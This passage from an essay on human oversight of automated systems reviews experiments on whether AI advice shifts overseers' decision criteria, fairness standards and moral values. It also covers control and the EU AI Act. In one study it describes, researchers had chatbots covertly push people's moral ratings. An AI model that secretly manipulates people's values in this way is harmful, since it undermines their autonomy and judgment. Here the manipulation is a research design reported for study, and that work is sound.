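where p is the share of settings that are harmful. With p at one half and equal costs, the bracket is 1 and c is 0. To reach 0.5 with a d′ of 2, the bracket must be about 2.7. The officer may now believe that harmless settings are 2.7 times as common as harmful ones, which is a belief change. Or the officer may hold the same beliefs as before but treat a needless stop as 2.7 times as bad as a missed injury. That would be a weight change, unless the employer has started to punish stoppages.

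In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to study AI advice. They gave 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group worked alone. Other groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

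All three kinds of recommendation made people readier to say that the theme was there. Their criterion for saying so was lower than the control group's by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so measuring performance alone would have missed the shift. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion shifted just as much.

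People who received a plain or explained recommendation also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles, which came with feedback, and the last ten, which did not. Benk and Miller suggest that recommendations act as a moving anchor.

This is good evidence that AI advice can change how much evidence people require, but it doesn't show that overseers will become more permissive. The participants said yes more readily, which for a forensic analyst, Benk and Miller's example, would mean more false accusations. But a safety officer says yes to stop the line, so the same shift would lead to more interventions.

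The shift may not involve values either. Participants may have learned from the AI to expect more themes, or accepted its answer whenever it found a theme, which would be automation bias. The task was a word puzzle with no victims, so it could not show whether participants came to care less about people who are harmed.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

In an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bad advice disadvantaged real people, though only by small amounts of money (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They did as many arithmetic problems as they could in five minutes and decided how much of the return on a loan to send back to the lender. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals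 chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many problems one of their chosen applicants had done, or how much that applicant had repaid.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers explained this to them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

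Despite the warning, the professionals using the generic AI followed it as readily as their colleagues followed the fair one. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Still, the AIs changed which applicants they favoured. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

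Before choosing, the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. These stated preferences predicted their choices about as strongly with an AI as without one, so the advice seems to have influenced them without displacing their own standard. But Gaudeul and colleagues did not ask about preferences again afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether those preferences changed. The experiment also gave the professionals a financial reason to follow bad advice, because most of them would have earned more by always following either AI.

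The finding about company interests comes from a different part of the project, which used interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view and weren't willing to challenge the organisation's guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

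EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding comes from thirteen volunteers, too few to show how often this happens. They also described something closer to compliance or loyalty than to goal adoption. People who knowingly put their own view of fairness second still hold that view, and could act on it if their employer's guidelines changed.

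Both AIs in this experiment had the same objective, to predict how applicants would perform. A direct test of the second premise would give overseers the same system, show them different objectives for it, and measure how they judged its harm. Neither the Joint Research Centre's experiment nor Green and Chen's did this. Armstrong's Panalba exercise gave directors different objectives, but it had no automated system.

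An experiment could test whether a displayed objective changes overseers' judgment by keeping their job description and pay the same and changing only the screen. One group would review settings for a sorting line with a large counter showing parcels per hour. Another would review the same settings with a counter showing an irrelevant number, such as the motor's temperature. Both would estimate each setting's chance of injury before deciding whether to stop it. If both groups gave the same estimates but the first required a higher chance of injury before stopping a setting, the displayed objective would have changed how its members weighed injuries.

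### Values after a conversation with a chatbot

Most of the recent evidence on whether people notice a shift in their values, and whether the shift lasts, comes from people who talked with a chatbot rather than people who ran or supervised a system. Unlike a production counter, which only shows a number, a chatbot can argue and respond to objections.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below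 5. Forty-seven people rated the same acts again 14 to 16 days later.

| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts towards leniency were large by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.83 to 1.05), and the shifts towards strictness were larger. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation, so it is safer to say only that the effect lasted.

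The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings also tend to drift that way by chance when people give them a second time. Comparing these ratings with those from the neutral conversations does not rule out such drift, because the neutral conversations started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude it as the explanation.

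Even so, a lasting change of mind about particular acts may not reflect a change in general moral standards. Participants rated the same acts each time and may have remembered a good argument about one of them, such as the case of the manager's relative. Their views on how severely to punish people did not change consistently. New cases at the follow-up would have shown whether participants had also changed their judgments of other acts.

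Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did use new cases in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, and found that the change soon faded. Each of their 200 participants, all US adults, read three real dilemmas from an online forum and wrote advice on them. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. For the second dilemma, 150 people first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their values.

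People who had talked with a chatbot gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than people who had read the text did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was −0.06 to 0.08 points and no longer statistically significant. The median session took 29 minutes, so the shift faded within minutes.

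Most of the shift came from higher ratings of values such as personal success, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. In the warehouse manager's rule, this corresponds to g rising while h stays about the same, so a manager who changed in this way could still truthfully say that workers' health mattered as much as ever.

The two studies' results may differ because the chatbots did different things. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a verdict on a case, and participants later judged that case again. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots emphasized some considerations over others, and the effect may have faded once people turned to another problem. An overseer sees similar cases every night with the same figure on the screen, so an effect that fades in minutes could return at the start of each shift.

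The argument therefore doesn't really need its fourth premise. Even if an overseer's standard shifts only while the figure is visible, it has still shifted when the overseer decides. Whether it recovers between sessions matters more for choosing a remedy. If it recovers, a colleague away from the screen could review the doubtful cases. Otherwise, an experienced operator who becomes a safety officer would bring the shifted standard to the new job.

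### Whether people notice

Neither study asked participants directly whether they had noticed a change in their own values. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still realise that it is trying to persuade them, and they may realise this without noticing that their values have changed.

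Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted. They also describe earlier research on an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Most users were unaware of its influence on their attitudes, and warnings did not reduce the effect. Green and Chen's participants reported no change in their priorities after seeing a risk score, although it is uncertain whether their priorities had changed. Nobody has asked overseers themselves, but these results make it plausible that they would miss a gradual shift.

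Some people notice a system's influence and resist it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people in the United States discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for a decrease, one argued for an increase, and one stayed neutral. All three used the same facts, and both persuasive chatbots appealed to fiscal responsibility. Support for spending, measured on an eight-point scale, fell by 0.44 points among people who spoke with the chatbot arguing for a decrease. It rose by 0.18 points with the one arguing for an increase and fell by 0.25 points with the neutral one. Only the chatbot arguing for an increase had an effect significantly different from the neutral one's.

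Wise and colleagues also read the conversations and concluded that the persuasive chatbots had often backfired. They judged that this happened with 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot for lower spending and 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the one for higher spending. Some participants became angry, and one asked how many times the chatbot thought we need to be able to destroy the world.

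The ratings give much weaker support for a backfire. Twelve of the 35 conservatives raised their rating after the chatbot argued for cuts, but so did 9 of the 35 who had talked with the neutral chatbot. Among liberals, 37 per cent raised their rating after the chatbot argued for more spending and 11 per cent lowered it, compared with 13 per cent who lowered it after the neutral conversation. Most of the liberals whom Wise and colleagues counted as a backfire had kept a rating that was already low rather than lowering it.

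Resistance still matters for overseers because it shows that people can keep a standard when they recognise a challenge to it. The challenge is obvious when a chatbot argues for a bigger army, but a parcels-per-hour counter only displays a number, so an overseer may never find a reason to object.

### Whether an overseer should share the objective

Some might argue that oversight doesn't need an independent standard, since a good overseer might simply want what the system is meant to achieve. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their conditions for control is that the goals of each part of an organisation are sufficiently aligned with the organisation's higher-level goals. An overseer is one of those parts. A hospital trying to reduce infections, for example, is better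 off if the person overseeing its infection-control software also wants fewer infections.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows how an overseer's own standard can cause harm. Some professionals overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. They judged independently of the system, but the applicants would have been treated more fairly if the professionals had followed it more closely.

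Overseers should share the organisation's higher-level goal, which may be broader than the system's objective. For example, a warehouse company presumably wants to deliver parcels without injuring anyone, but its software is designed only to maximise parcels per hour. An overseer who shares the company's whole goal will sometimes stop the line to prevent an injury, which an overseer who has adopted the software's objective no longer has a reason to do.

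Chin and colleagues also count being unable to change the goals as a way of losing control. To see that an objective needs changing, someone has to judge it by another standard. The fifth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Overseers can safely share an objective as far as it covers what matters, but they need a standard from outside the system to judge the objective's side effects.

European law seems to expect overseers to keep some standard of their own. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights, and asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act also has providers of AI systems document how accurate their systems should be, so overseers at the organisations that use them seem to be responsible for checking performance against the provider's own figure.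 But Article 14 covers more than accuracy, so an overseer who finds recruitment software as accurate as the provider promised must still consider whether it discriminates.

It is less clear whose idea of discrimination the overseer should apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation of fairness would be binding. Suppose a provider considers its software fair if it shortlists the same proportion of men and women. An overseer might object that it rejects well-qualified women who took time off to raise children. If the provider's definition is binding, the overseer has to judge the software by that definition and approve the shortlist despite the objection.

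Allowing the overseer to use a different definition makes oversight more independent but harder to check. Two conscientious overseers could disagree about the same shortlist, and there would be no agreed right answer to show which of them the software had influenced. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. Proving goal adoption would be even harder, because an expert would also have to know how the overseer used to weigh the harm.

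An employer could track whether new overseers keep their own standard by having them judge cases whose likely harm is known before they start work, then similar cases every few months, mixed in with their normal work. If they still estimated the harm correctly but stopped fewer of the harmful settings, their standard would have changed, and the employer could find out whether pressure to avoid stoppages was the cause. The Panalba results suggest that overseers should also have an explicit duty to the people at risk, since figures on harm alone did not make the boards more careful.
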